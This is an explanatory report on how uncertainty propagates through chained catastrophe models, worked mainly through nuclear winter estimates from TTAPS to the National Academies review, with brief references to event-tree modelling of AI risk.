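# Uncertainty in chained catastrophe models, from nuclear winter to AI risk

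## What is a chained catastrophe model, and where does its uncertainty come from?

A chained catastrophe model estimates the likelihood or consequences of a disaster by linking several models or judgements, called stages, so that the output of each becomes the input of the next. Researchers build such chains for disasters that have never happened. The most developed example concerns nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would dim the sun, cool the planet and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The hypothesis has been familiar since a set of predictions in 1983.

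Researchers use a chained model when a disaster is too rare to measure directly. An insurer can estimate the yearly loss from house fires by counting past fires, but there is no such record for nuclear winter, and nobody can stage one as an experiment. Nuclear weapons have struck two cities, both in August 1945, and it remains unclear whether those fires affected the global environment. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a literature review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how researchers break the phenomenon into its constituent processes, study each one through theory, simulation and observation of similar events, and then work out how the processes interact.

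Dividing a catastrophe into stages lets modelers draw on evidence from real events. Wildfires show how smoke rises, volcanic eruptions show how long particles stay aloft, and past famines show what happens to people when food runs short. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, relied on such analogues and called them inherently imperfect. Forests burn differently from suburbs, and volcanoes put mainly sulphur compounds, not soot, into the upper air. The links between stages are also hard to test, because the evidence for each stage comes from a different kind of event and no recorded event has gone through all of them.

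### From warheads to harvests

The nuclear winter chain begins with a war scenario, which specifies the number of warheads that explode, their power, the height of the explosions, the targets, the season and the weather. The National Academies committee offers four baseline scenarios, which are a single detonation and exchanges of 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads.

The next step is ignition. The flash of heat from a nuclear fireball can set materials alight kilometres away, unless hills, haze or buildings block it. The blast wave arrives later, and its effect on the fires is poorly understood. It can blow out flames, but it also leaves smouldering rubble and starts new fires in damaged buildings.

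How much then burns depends on wind, moisture, terrain and, above all, fuel loading, the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area. Where fuel is dense and the wind is light, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from every side, consumes almost everything burnable within it and drives up a tall column of smoke. A firestorm formed at Hiroshima. The fire at Nagasaki burned only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because the city had less fuel and more firebreaks, or because hills shielded parts of it from the flash. Scouras and colleagues point out that several studies nonetheless assume that every detonation burns 13 square kilometres, the area burned at Hiroshima.

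Smoke affects the climate mainly through its soot, or black carbon, the dark part that absorbs sunlight. Researchers measure soot in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes. Much of the rest of the smoke is organic matter, which absorbs far less. The share of soot depends on the fuel and the intensity of the fire. Very intense fires tend to give off less smoke, but a larger share of it is soot. For cities, estimates of this share are close to guesswork. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on the problem since the 1980s, says in the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that measurements of smoke from burning buildings do not exist.

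The fire's heat carries the smoke upward, a process called lofting. Water vapour condensing inside the plume releases more heat and can lift it several kilometres higher, but the condensation can also produce rain that brings some of the soot straight back down. Winds spread the remaining soot around the hemisphere and beyond. The smoke dims the sunlight reaching the ground, the land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall patterns shift. Crop yields then fall. How many people die depends on food stocks, on trade, and on what governments and households do when prices rise.

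The National Academies committee finds that the larger uncertainties in the chain are near the beginning, in the fires and their emissions, and at the end, in the effects on food and society.

### Why soot above the weather lasts for years

Almost every later step in the chain depends on how high the soot rises. The lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, extends to roughly 7 kilometres at the poles and more than twice that at the equator. Air in this layer generally gets colder with height, so warm air from below can keep rising, and its moisture condenses into cloud and falls as rain. Soot in the troposphere is soon taken up by cloud droplets or swept out of the air by falling rain. The National Academies committee estimates that particles that take up water stay in the air for about a week.

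The stratosphere is the layer above the troposphere. Ozone there absorbs sunlight and warms the air, so temperature rises with height. Warm air above cooler air resists vertical mixing. The stratosphere is also very dry, and rain does not form there. That leaves gravity to remove particles, and particles this small sink slowly. In still air at ground-level pressure, a sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across sinks about three metres a day. Volcanic particles in the stratosphere typically last from one to several years.

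Unlike most volcanic particles, soot absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises with that air. After the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020, satellites tracked smoke rising from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March. If a fire's smoke reaches the top of the troposphere and isn't removed by rain there, solar heating can therefore lift it the rest of the way into the stratosphere. Smoke that stops at 2 to 4 kilometres has a negligible effect on climate in the simulations the committee reviewed.

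The committee also used the Australian fires to make a rough estimate of the share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere. It combined satellite estimates of the smoke at the ground and in the stratosphere and got a little over a quarter, with an error nearly as large as the estimate itself.

### Quantities and probabilities

Each stage of the nuclear winter chain passes a quantity to the next, such as square kilometres burned, teragrams of soot or degrees of cooling. In a 2007 calculation that the National Academies committee summarises, a climate model started with 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere and produced global cooling of about 1.25°C and a fall in precipitation of roughly 10 per cent. A crop model can start from those two figures. The calculation assumes that the war happens and does not estimate its likelihood.

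Other chains consist of probabilities. Each stage is an event that may or may not happen, and it is assigned a conditional probability, the probability that it happens given that the earlier events have happened. Safety engineers at nuclear power plants have long worked this way. For a plant that loses its outside electricity supply, they estimate the probability that the backup generators fail to start, then that the crew fails to restore power before the reactor core overheats, and then that the containment building fails. They draw these stages as an event tree and multiply the probabilities along a branch to get the chance of the accident at its end. Estimates of AI catastrophe mostly take this second form, either as an event tree or as a series of premises. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an event tree that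 runs from the release of a poorly safeguarded model to a widespread power-grid failure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith presents his argument about power-seeking AI as a series of premises.

The two forms differ in how large their errors can be and in how they can be checked. An estimate of soot can be ten times too high or too low, whereas a probability cannot exceed one. Soot can also be measured, at least for a single fire, so a modeller who predicted 2 Tg can learn that the answer was 0.4 Tg. A single case cannot test a probability of 30 per cent, because either outcome is compatible with it.

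Real problems often mix the two. Whether a firestorm forms is a yes-or-no event in the middle of a chain of quantities, and it changes how much soot reaches the next stage. Estimating the yearly risk of famine from nuclear war, rather than the famine a given war would cause, also requires a probability of war at the start of the physical chain.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value of a number in a model whose form the modeller accepts. One such number is the proportion of black carbon, or soot, in smoke. Researchers reproduced the observed rise of the Australian smoke by assuming that it was about 2.5 per cent black carbon. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed that the smoke in the stratosphere is pure black carbon, which would heat up and climb much faster and stay aloft longer. The right figure for a burning city is presumably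 somewhere between the two, but nobody has established where.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right form, including which stages and processes belong in it. Most simulations of fire plumes include how wind carries smoke but not how smoke changes the wind by shading the ground and heating the air. Sometimes nobody had thought to look for the missing process. Studies of the 2020 Australian smoke found that the chlorine reactions that destroy ozone on the surface of volcanic particles probably occur on smoke particles too, a result the National Academies committee calls surprising. The nuclear war models in the literature had left those reactions out, and adjusting the numbers already in them would not have revealed the omission.

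Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about the human choices from which a model should start. The term comes from climate science, where *Chapter 7* of a primer from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) attributes it to "unknown societal choices". In the nuclear case, governments and generals make those choices. Some older analyses assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, while the National Academies committee thinks about half is more likely. The choice of targets also matters, because warheads aimed at city centres would burn far more material than warheads aimed at isolated missile silos. Better atmospheric science cannot settle any of this, so modellers usually run several scenarios and report each one separately, often without saying how probable it is.

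The line between the first two kinds is blurry, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges in NUREG-1855 (2017), its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk studies. For example, one modeller might assume that rain forming inside a smoke plume removes a fixed fraction of the soot, while another might simulate the clouds. The first modeller can vary the fraction between a low and a high value and report the spread as parameter uncertainty, but that spread doesn't show whether any fixed fraction can adequately represent a cloud. The NRC also puts omitted contributors in a separate category, "completeness uncertainty". In a chained model, omissions are a form of structural uncertainty, and often the most troublesome one, because the modeller has no number to vary for an omitted process.

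Uncertainty in any of these categories can come from chance or from lack of knowledge. The wind over a city on the day of an attack is a matter of chance, and even a modeller who understood fires perfectly would not know it in advance. The amount of soot that a tonne of burning apartment block gives off is uncertain for lack of knowledge, which measurement could reduce. Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Climate modellers can isolate chance by running one model twice. The IPCC's *Chapter 1*, the framing chapter of the sixth assessment by the United Nations' climate science panel, includes a regional example in which two runs of the same model, with the same emissions, differ by 1°C in their averages for 2081–2100 purely because of natural climate variability.

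This difference is easy to miss in a chain of probabilities, because chance and ignorance both appear as a number between zero and one. A generator that has failed in one test out of twenty has a failure probability of about 5 per cent. A generator that nobody has ever tested is given the same figure if an expert guesses 5 per cent, even though no test results support it.

### The interface variable

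An interface variable is a quantity that one stage of the chain outputs and the next uses as input. In the nuclear winter chain, the most important one is the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies committee divides the field into two tasks. The first is to work out what particles a war would put into the air and where they would go, and the second is to work out how they would affect climate, ecosystems and society. The first task produces the estimate of soot mass that the second uses.

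Because of this meeting point, specialists can work on one half of the problem without settling the other. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates the additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia without modeling any fires. It uses existing simulations with 5 Tg of soot, for a war between India and Pakistan, and 150 Tg, for one between the United States and Russia. According to Scouras and colleagues, some studies also leave out the war and start from a postulated injection of smoke.

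The interface is also the best place to compare rival models. Suppose two teams model the same war, and one forecasts famine while the other forecasts a slightly cool summer. Comparing their soot masses shows how much of the disagreement arose before the climate calculation, and running both climate models on the same soot mass shows how much arises from that point on. The final figures alone don't show whether the teams disagree about fires, climate or crops. They can even match by accident, if one team has twice the soot and a climate model half as sensitive. For closely similar India–Pakistan scenarios, published soot estimates include roughly 5 Tg and roughly 0.2 Tg, a difference of about twenty-five times before any climate modelling. The National Academies committee names the mass reaching the stratosphere as one of the main reasons why studies of the same exchange predict different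 climates.

Height, composition and season matter at the interface as well as mass, so 5 Tg of pure soot at 20 kilometres is a different input from 5 Tg of mixed smoke at 10. Of the two estimates just compared, the larger is for soot placed in the upper troposphere and the smaller is for soot above 12 kilometres, so a fair comparison requires converting them to the same measure first.

The National Academies committee proposes organising future research around these handovers, through a series of model comparisons. Researchers at each stage would identify the lowest and highest plausible outputs, then give the next stage a fixed set of inputs that covers the range. Climate modellers, for example, would all run the same few soot loads, so any spread in their results would come from the climate models alone. This is a good way to find out how much uncertainty each stage contributes. It does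 not supply an estimate for the whole chain, because a table of coolings for 1, 5 and 50 Tg of soot does not show which of those loads a particular war would produce.

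## How do errors combine when one model feeds the next?

An estimate for a particular war uses every model in the chain, so an error in the fire estimate carries through to the estimates of smoke, sunlight and harvest. The size of the final error depends on whether later errors offset the first or add to it, and on how strongly each stage responds to its input.

Stages that multiply are the easiest to analyse, and the nuclear winter chain begins with several. The mass of smoke from a burning city is the area burned, times the burnable fuel per unit area, times the fraction of that fuel that turns into smoke, times the fraction of smoke that rain does not wash out immediately. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum and puts errors in different units on one scale. An estimate three times too high is off by log 3, and one three times too low is off by minus log 3, whether it is in square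 kilometres or grams.

### Adding errors on a log scale

Statisticians measure the spread of an uncertain number by its standard deviation or by its variance, which is the standard deviation squared. When two errors are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Standard deviations of 3 and 4 therefore combine to the square root of 9 plus 16, which is 5, rather than to 7. Engineers call this adding in quadrature. The total is less than 7 because an underestimate at one stage often offsets an overestimate at another.

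Suppose a chain has five stages whose results are multiplied together, and the modeller knows each result within a factor of 3. Here "within" means one standard deviation on the log scale, which covers about two-thirds of the probability in a bell-shaped distribution. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the product on that scale is √5 times that of a single stage, so the modeller knows the product within a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. A best estimate of 10 Tg would then have a range from a little under 1 Tg to nearly 120 Tg.

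The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all five estimates err in the same direction by the same factor, nothing cancels and the combined factor is 3^5, or 243. Most real cases lie somewhere between. For n stages with the same log standard deviation s, and the same correlation ρ between every pair of errors, the variance of the total is

n × s² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

With five stages and a correlation of 0.5, the total variance is 15s², and the combined factor is 3^√15, or about 70. Even a correlation of 0.1, too weak to notice in a small set of observations, raises the factor from 12 with no correlation to 18.

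Errors are correlated when they have a common cause. A drought would enlarge the burned area, dry the fuel so that more of it burns, and reduce the rain that removes smoke. The common cause can also be a mistake of judgement. A modeller who extrapolates from laboratory fires to whole cities may get both the fuel consumption and the smoke fraction wrong. Errors can also offset each other. For example, intense fires tend to make less smoke but with more soot in it, and a modeller who ignores this will overstate the uncertainty about soot.

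Modellers sometimes create offsetting errors by tuning. *Climate change impacts on groundwater hydrology* (Refsgaard, Sonnenborg and colleagues, 2016) describes a Danish project that replaced a regional climate model's simple treatment of the land surface with a far more detailed water model, calibrated to field data. In a one-year run, the errors in rainfall, temperature and several other variables were as large as before or slightly larger. The climate model's developers had adjusted it over the years to match observations, which had probably made errors in its parts cancel out. A later seven-year run simulated rainfall significantly better, but the earlier result suggests that improving one stage of a chain may not improve the whole.

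### Smoke from the outer city

One published set of ranges shows how much these assumptions matter. In *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 article in *Physics Today*, Levi and Rothman treated forests, inner cities and outer cities as separate regions that a large nuclear war might burn. For each region, they used their own judgement of the evidence to set a low and a high value for each of the four factors. The table gives their ranges for outer cities, which produced most of the smoke in their estimates, and each factor's share of the combined uncertainty.

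| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low | Share of squared log range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 57,000 km² | 228,000 km² | 4 | 31% |
| Fuel loading | 1 g/cm² | 4 g/cm² | 4 | 31% |
| Fraction of fuel emitted as smoke | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 31% |
| Share of smoke surviving the first rain | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8% |

The ranges come from Levi and Rothman's article. The shares, and the calculations below unless otherwise stated, are this report's own, based on those ranges.

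A fuel loading of 1 g/cm² is 10,000 tonnes per square kilometre, so the low values give 570 Tg of fuel. One per cent of that becomes smoke, and rain removes half the smoke, which leaves about 3 Tg. The high values give 9,120 Tg of fuel and leave 365 Tg, 128 times as much smoke as the low values do.

Either extreme requires all four factors to be at the same end of their ranges. If every value within a range is equally likely, the chance that all four fall in the top tenth is one in 10,000 when the factors are independent and one in ten when they are perfectly positively correlated.

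Levi and Rothman treated all values within each range as equally likely. On that assumption, if the factors are independent, the mean is 67 Tg and the standard deviation is 45 Tg, with about 90% of outcomes between 16 and 160 Tg. If the factors all rise and fall exactly together, the mean is 105 Tg and the standard deviation is 102 Tg, with 90% of outcomes between about 5 and 320 Tg.

Dependence has raised both the average and the spread here. For example, suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 4. If they are independent, the possible products are 1, 4, 4 and 16, which average 6.25. If they always take the same value, the only products are 1 and 16, which average 8.5. The average rises because combining a large area with heavy fuel adds more to it than combining a small area with light fuel takes away.

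Levi and Rothman published a range of 3 to 228 Tg of smoke for outer cities. The lower end is the product of the four low values, but the upper end is well below the product of the high ones. They say they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the product and took a range of two standard deviations. With independent factors, that method gives an upper end of only about 157 Tg and a lower end below zero, which is impossible for a mass of smoke. The article gives no further working. Products of this kind have a long upper tail, so a range calculated on a log scale is safer than one symmetric about the mean.

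The total for all three regions is 4 to 318 Tg, which matches the sum of the regional lower bounds (0.5, 0.6 and 3 Tg) and the sum of the upper bounds (33, 57 and 228 Tg). Adding bounds this way assumes that smoke from forests, inner cities and outer cities is either at the low end of its range in all three or at the high end in all three. If the regional errors were independent, adding the half-widths in quadrature would give roughly 44 to 278 Tg.

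The wider range has some merit. Levi and Rothman set the low values for burned urban area by supposing that warheads aimed at the same city might overlap by a factor of four, which would shrink the burned area in both the inner and outer city. They also used the same range for the smoke fraction in all three regions, so an error in measuring smoke from fires could well affect all of them. There is less reason to assume that errors for forests and cities move together.

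### Which stage carries the spread

The last column of the table shows the squared logarithm of each factor's high-to-low ratio, divided by the sum of those squares. Squared ranges are the right comparison because variances add when errors are independent. Three factors contribute about 31 per cent each, and rain contributes 8 per cent.

If the errors are independent, test fires that established the smoke fraction exactly would remove 31 per cent of the variance. Because the spread is the square root of the variance, the combined range on the log scale would narrow by only about 17 per cent. Establishing the fuel loading as well would bring the reduction to 38 per cent, while resolving the uncertainty about rain alone would narrow the range by 4 per cent. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the log ranges themselves would add, and establishing the smoke fraction would narrow the total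 by 29 per cent. How much a measurement would narrow the range therefore depends on the same unknown correlations as the range itself.

When one stage is much more uncertain than the rest, it can account for most of the total uncertainty. If four stages are each known within a factor of 2 and a fifth within a factor of 10, their errors combine in quadrature to a factor of about 15, and the fifth stage accounts for 73 per cent of the variance. Perfect knowledge of the other four would only reduce the total to a factor of 10.

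### Stages that amplify or absorb an error

So far, a 10 per cent error in any factor has meant a 10 per cent error in the product. But many stages do not respond in proportion to their inputs. For example, a little smoke dims sunlight strongly, but more smoke has only a weak effect once the sky is already dark.

The calculation uses optical depth (τ), a measure of how much a layer of smoke dims light. It is the mass of smoke above each square metre of ground multiplied by the light-absorbing area of each gram. With the sun overhead, and counting absorption alone, the share of direct light that gets through is exp(−τ), so each additional unit of optical depth divides the remaining light by e, about 2.7.

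Suppose the outer-city smoke spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, an area of 255 million square kilometres, and each gram absorbs as much light as a surface of 4 square metres, the middle of Levi and Rothman's range for cities. Then 16 Tg of smoke gives an optical depth of 0.25 and blocks 22 per cent of the light. Doubling the smoke to 32 Tg raises the loss to 39 per cent. At the upper end of the smoke range, 160 Tg gives an optical depth of 2.5 and blocks 92 per cent, and doubling it to 320 Tg raises the loss only to 99 per cent. An error of a factor of two therefore matters much more in the first case than in the second, where little light is left to block.

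Whether the second error is harmless depends on which quantity the next model uses. Between 160 and 320 Tg, the light lost rises only from 92 to 99.3 per cent, but the light remaining falls from 8 to 0.7 per cent, about a twelfth of what it was. The error nearly disappears in a model driven by the total loss of solar energy, but it may become much larger in one that estimates whether plants still receive enough light to grow.

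A stage's elasticity is the percentage change in its output for a 1 per cent change in its input. In the example, the elasticity for light lost is about 0.9 at 16 Tg and 0.2 at 160 Tg. Each stage multiplies a small percentage error by its elasticity, so a 10 per cent error that passes through a stage with elasticity 2 and then one with elasticity 0.3 comes out as about 6 per cent. The rule for products is the special case in which every elasticity is 1. The elasticity changes over the range of a large error, so the modeller has to run the values through the stage itself.

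Flood models show the same flattening. *Propagation of hydro-meteorological uncertainty in a model cascade framework to inundation prediction* traced errors in predicted rainfall through a chain of three models for a November 2009 flood in south-eastern Mexico. Uncertainty from the weather and river models affected the predicted depth of the water more than the flooded area. One would expect this in a valley, where extra water soon reaches the steeper sides and then deepens more than it spreads. A rainfall error that barely changes a map of flooded streets can therefore still seriously affect an estimate of damage to houses.

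Soot can also affect stages of the chain that are modelled before or alongside it. Levi and Rothman describe a simulation that began with 170 Tg of smoke between 2 and 5 kilometres up, in July. With solar heating of the smoke included, about ten times as much remained after three weeks as without it. In January the ratio was three. The smoke may also cool the ground enough to suppress rising air and the rain that would have washed it out. A one-way chain leaves out these feedbacks unless a single model contains both processes. If a heavier load rises further and dries the air more, a modeller who overestimates the mass of smoke will also overestimate the share that survives, and treating the two as independent will understate the range of possible outcomes.

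At the low end, even the direction of the effect is in doubt. Levi and Rothman point out that a thin layer of smoke at low altitude might warm the ground slightly. A multiplying factor can't represent an error that changes the sign of the answer.

### Why an average input gives the wrong average output

When a model responds unevenly to changes in its input, passing it only a best estimate can also bias its answer, even if that estimate is correct on average.

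An even layer of smoke with an optical depth of 1, for example, lets through 37 per cent of the light. If the same smoke covers only half the area, with an optical depth of 2, the average optical depth is still 1, but 57 per cent of the light gets through. Levi and Rothman note that patchy smoke has less overall effect on climate for this reason. In one simulation they cite, however, the patches had spread into a nearly even layer after about a month.

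The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty. If a modeller thinks optical depths of 0 and 2 are equally likely, the expected light is 57 per cent, but running the model once on the average depth gives 37 per cent. The direction of the error depends on the shape of the response and on what is being averaged. The single run overstates the darkening here, but it would usually understate damage from warming, because each extra degree tends to do more harm than the last. Lewandowsky (2014) shows that wherever damage curves upward in this way, greater uncertainty about warming means greater expected damage. If damage is the square of the warming, warming of exactly 3°C causes 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 1°C or 5°C causes 13 on average.

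### The cascade of uncertainty

Climate researchers ran into these problems early, because their chain runs from future emissions through global and regional climate to crops, rivers and costs. According to the IPCC's *Working Group II* report of 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "cascade of uncertainty" in 1983, and Ann Henderson-Sellers wrote of an "uncertainty explosion" ten years later. Wilby and Dessai (2010), in *Robust adaptation to climate change*, drew the best-known version, a pyramid that starts with future society at its tip and widens through emissions, climate models and local impacts to adaptation measures at its base. For nuclear war, the National Academies committee similarly claims that uncertainty accumulates along the whole pathway.

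The range of results widens partly because modellers make choices at every stage. Smith, Wilby and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty*, explain that each choice of emissions path, climate model or starting condition leads to a different result, and that the range grows as modellers explore more combinations. The number of combinations rises quickly. Refsgaard and colleagues cite a study of a single Canadian river basin that used two emissions scenarios, five global climate models, five sets of starting conditions, four methods of converting the results to local scale, three river models and ten sets of river parameters. Covering every combination would take 6,000 runs.

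A method that Smith and colleagues call bounding takes less work, since it passes only the most extreme results from each stage to the next. It suits an engineer who needs a credible worst case to choose the height of a sea wall. It is a poor guide to what is likely because, like the 3 to 365 Tg range for outer cities, it treats errors at every stage as perfectly correlated. The 2001 IPCC report warned that when researchers apply upper and lower limits in this way, the range of impacts commonly becomes too wide for practical use.

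Critics object that the pyramid makes growing uncertainty look inevitable. In the Danish research that Refsgaard and colleagues reviewed, some uncertainties grew on their way down the chain and others shrank almost to nothing. One group combined 11 climate models with six interpretations of the geology around a field of wells. The main source of uncertainty in this chain depended on which quantity the group was predicting. For groundwater levels and river flow, the choice of climate model mattered more than the geology. For the capture zone, the area of ground from which the wells draw their water, the choice of climate model made almost no difference and the geology dominated.

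Refsgaard and colleagues conclude that there is no general ranking of the sources of uncertainty, although natural climate variability and climate models often rank highest. For example, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes a study of low flows in the River Thames in which differences between global climate models were the most important source of uncertainty.

The width of a published range also depends on how thoroughly researchers explored the uncertainty. Mik-Meyer and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of flood risk that used chains of models and found no agreed practice for passing uncertainty along. Researchers sampled climate models widely but often explored the impact and damage models much less. A chain with twenty climate models and one damage model will appear to have most of its uncertainty in the climate, however uncertain the damage is. Comparisons between stages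 of the nuclear chain need the same caution, because many researchers have modelled some stages and very few have modelled others.

Another response is to leave stages out. *Resolving the cascade of uncertainty in global flood projections*, a preprint, describes a machine-learning method that estimates the size of a ten-year flood directly from climate model output, without a river model. Such a method has to learn from a record of past floods, and no comparable record exists for nuclear winter.

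### Monte Carlo simulation and its limits

Monte Carlo simulation is the standard way to carry whole distributions through a chain. The modeller assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the chain on those values and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the output. The method works for curved responses and thresholds, where the simple rule for products fails, because each draw goes through the actual stages.

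It also corrects the habit of treating every value in a final range as equally likely. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 gives an example from Australia, where several studies of water supply had treated the extremes of regional climate change as no less likely than the middle of the range. When a researcher instead sampled global warming and the local response to it at random and multiplied them, the extremes were much less likely than the middle, as in the outer-city calculation with independent factors.

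More draws reduce only the error from using a finite number of them. With 10,000 independent draws, the average for outer-city smoke would settle to within about half a teragram of 67 Tg, even if 1 to 4 g/cm² was not a sensible range for fuel.

The shape of the input distributions matters too. Levi and Rothman assumed that fuel loading was equally likely to take any value between 1 and 4 g/cm². It could instead be uniform on a log scale, which makes a value between 1 and 2 as likely as one between 2 and 4. Someone who knows only that the fuel loading is uncertain by a factor of four has no obvious reason to prefer the first distribution. If all four factors are uniform on a log scale over the same ranges, the mean falls from 67 Tg to 42 Tg.

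Many Monte Carlo calculations draw each input separately, which assumes the inputs are independent. Modellers can instead specify dependence, for instance with a copula, a function that describes how inputs vary together without changing the distribution of each one. They need some basis for choosing the form and strength of that dependence, and data that cover two stages at once are scarce. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for AI risk models and note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

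Lack of knowledge makes errors dependent on one another. In *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, the climate scientist Theodore Shepherd (2019) argues that such uncertainty should not be treated as chance, because a modeller who has a physical fact wrong is wrong in every case to which it applies. This argument is central to his criticism of the standard approach.

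Shepherd's example is winter rainfall around the Mediterranean. At 1.5°C of global warming, the projected drying is 0.09 millimetres a day, with a range of 0.04 to 0.15. At 2°C it is 0.12, with a range of 0.05 to 0.20. The ranges overlap so much that the extra half degree seems to make no clear difference. But both ranges are wide mostly because of the same unknown, how winds over the region will change, so Shepherd compares the two levels of warming under the same wind pattern. The drying goes from 0.04 to 0.05 under the mildest pattern, from 0.09 to 0.12 under the middle one, and from 0.15 to 0.20 under the most severe, an increase of a quarter to a third in each case.

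Shepherd calls each fixed pattern a storyline, and does not attach a probability to it unless there is a scientific basis for one. The same idea applies to nuclear war. The fraction of a burning city that turns into soot is poorly known, but if two wars would burn similar cities, the same unknown fraction applies to both. A modeller can then be far more confident about how much worse the larger war would be than about how bad either would be. Drawing a separate soot fraction for each war would make the comparison look less certain than it is.

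None of these refinements helps with a process the model leaves out. Modellers often run several models and treat the spread of results as a measure of structural uncertainty. Shepherd objects that climate models share many deficiencies, so the whole group may be biased in the same direction. Deliberate omissions have a similar effect. Mik-Meyer and colleagues warn that flood studies which exclude improbable but severe events can add to the uncertainty that no probability distribution captures.

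## How wide were the answers of the first nuclear winter models?

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a nuclear war set a million square kilometres of forest on fire, but they did not calculate the cooling. The first paper to do so was *Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions*, published in *Science* in December 1983. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote it, and the study is usually called TTAPS, after their initials. They adapted models they had built to study volcanic eruptions.

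### The 1983 calculation, stage by stage

The baseline war in TTAPS had a yield of 5,000 megatons, each equal to the energy released by a million tonnes of TNT. Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published that winter in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, put the number of explosions in the baseline war at 10,400 and the yield of the American and Soviet strategic arsenals at about 10,000 megatons. A fifth of the baseline yield fell on cities and industry, and the rest on military targets such as missile silos and air bases. More than half of the yield exploded at ground level, where it would also throw dust into the air.

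Fires then burned 240,000 square kilometres of city and 500,000 of forest. TTAPS assumed that firestorms would consume everything in the inner 5 per cent of the urban area, and that half the fuel in the rest would burn. In Levi and Rothman's reconstruction, forests produced 81 Tg of smoke, outer cities 115 Tg and city centres 14 Tg, after an allowance for rain forming over the urban fires. Smouldering fires brought the total to about 225 Tg.

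The smoke and dust were inputs to a one-dimensional model of the atmosphere, which simulated a single column of air representing the whole Northern Hemisphere. It calculated how sunlight, heat radiation and vertical mixing would change the temperature at each height. The smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the start, and the model had no winds to move it. It also had no oceans to store heat, so its temperatures strictly applied only to a planet covered entirely by land.

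In the baseline case, the land cooled by about 30°C within 20 days and was still colder than normal a year later. For many wars of several thousand megatons, daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could drop to between −15 and −25°C. Smoke caused the sudden cold, and dust prolonged it. Dust alone cooled the land by an average of about 3°C over the first year.

### What the authors said about their uncertainty

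The five authors called their results "necessarily imprecise" in the paper's abstract, because many different wars were possible (scenario uncertainty) and the physical parameters were uncertain (parameter uncertainty). They still judged the most probable effects to be serious. The abstract's caveat does not cover structural uncertainty, although the group did examine one large structural problem, the missing oceans. They ran the column with a sea surface as well as a land surface, and estimated that oceans would make the cooling about 30 per cent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 per cent smaller near coasts. A drop of 30°C would then become 21°C inland and 9°C at the coast.

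The group ran several dozen scenarios and considered a range for each key parameter. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan presented five of these scenarios. Three used "nominal" (most probable) values, and two used "severe" values, which were worse but still plausible. One nominal scenario made the deliberately cautious assumption that an attack on missile silos would start no fires. But none of the five used parameter values from the mild side of the range, so readers could see only how much worse than the best estimate the outcome might be.

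Sagan was open about what the model left out. Preliminary work suggested that winds would reduce the cooling by some 30 per cent, from 40°C to 30°C for example, but he ignored this correction "to provide a small margin of safety". He also ignored two effects that would prolong the cold. The upper troposphere might be too dry for rain to remove smoke there, and warm smoke above cold ground would suppress vertical mixing. These omissions don't cancel, because the first concerns how cold it gets and the other two how long the cold lasts. A margin of safety, though sensible in designing a bridge, shifts a forecast's central estimate, and readers have to correct for it.

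### The 100-megaton city attack

One TTAPS scenario that came up repeatedly in the debate was an attack on city centres with 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each. The total of 100 megatons was 2 per cent of the baseline yield, yet the attack produced about 60 per cent as much smoke, or roughly 135 Tg. The cooling was just as sharp, although land temperatures recovered within 300 days.

The choice of targets is part of the explanation, since most of the baseline yield fell on military sites, whereas every warhead in this attack fell where fuel is densest. But according to Levi and Rothman, TTAPS also changed the inputs for this attack. It doubled both the fuel loading and the share of urban land that counted as city centre, and more than doubled the share of fuel that became lasting smoke. Together, these increases multiplied the smoke by nearly ten. With the baseline inputs, the same attack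 would have produced about 14 Tg.

Sagan's notes give different inputs. The fires consume 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre in both cases, and the share that rises as smoke goes up from 1.1 to 3.3 per cent. At the higher share, 135 Tg of smoke would require about 41,000 square kilometres of burning city centre, compared with 12,000 in the baseline war. In both accounts, more than one factor has to rise at once.

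Some of the increase is defensible, because warheads aimed only at a city's densest districts would hit areas with more fuel per square kilometre than warheads spread across the whole city. But such targeting is no reason to expect rain to remove less of the smoke, and the doubled fuel loading was at the top of the range that Levi and Rothman considered plausible for inner cities. The case combined several high values, which is the bounding method described in the previous section, but Sagan's table labelled it "nominal", as if it were a best estimate.

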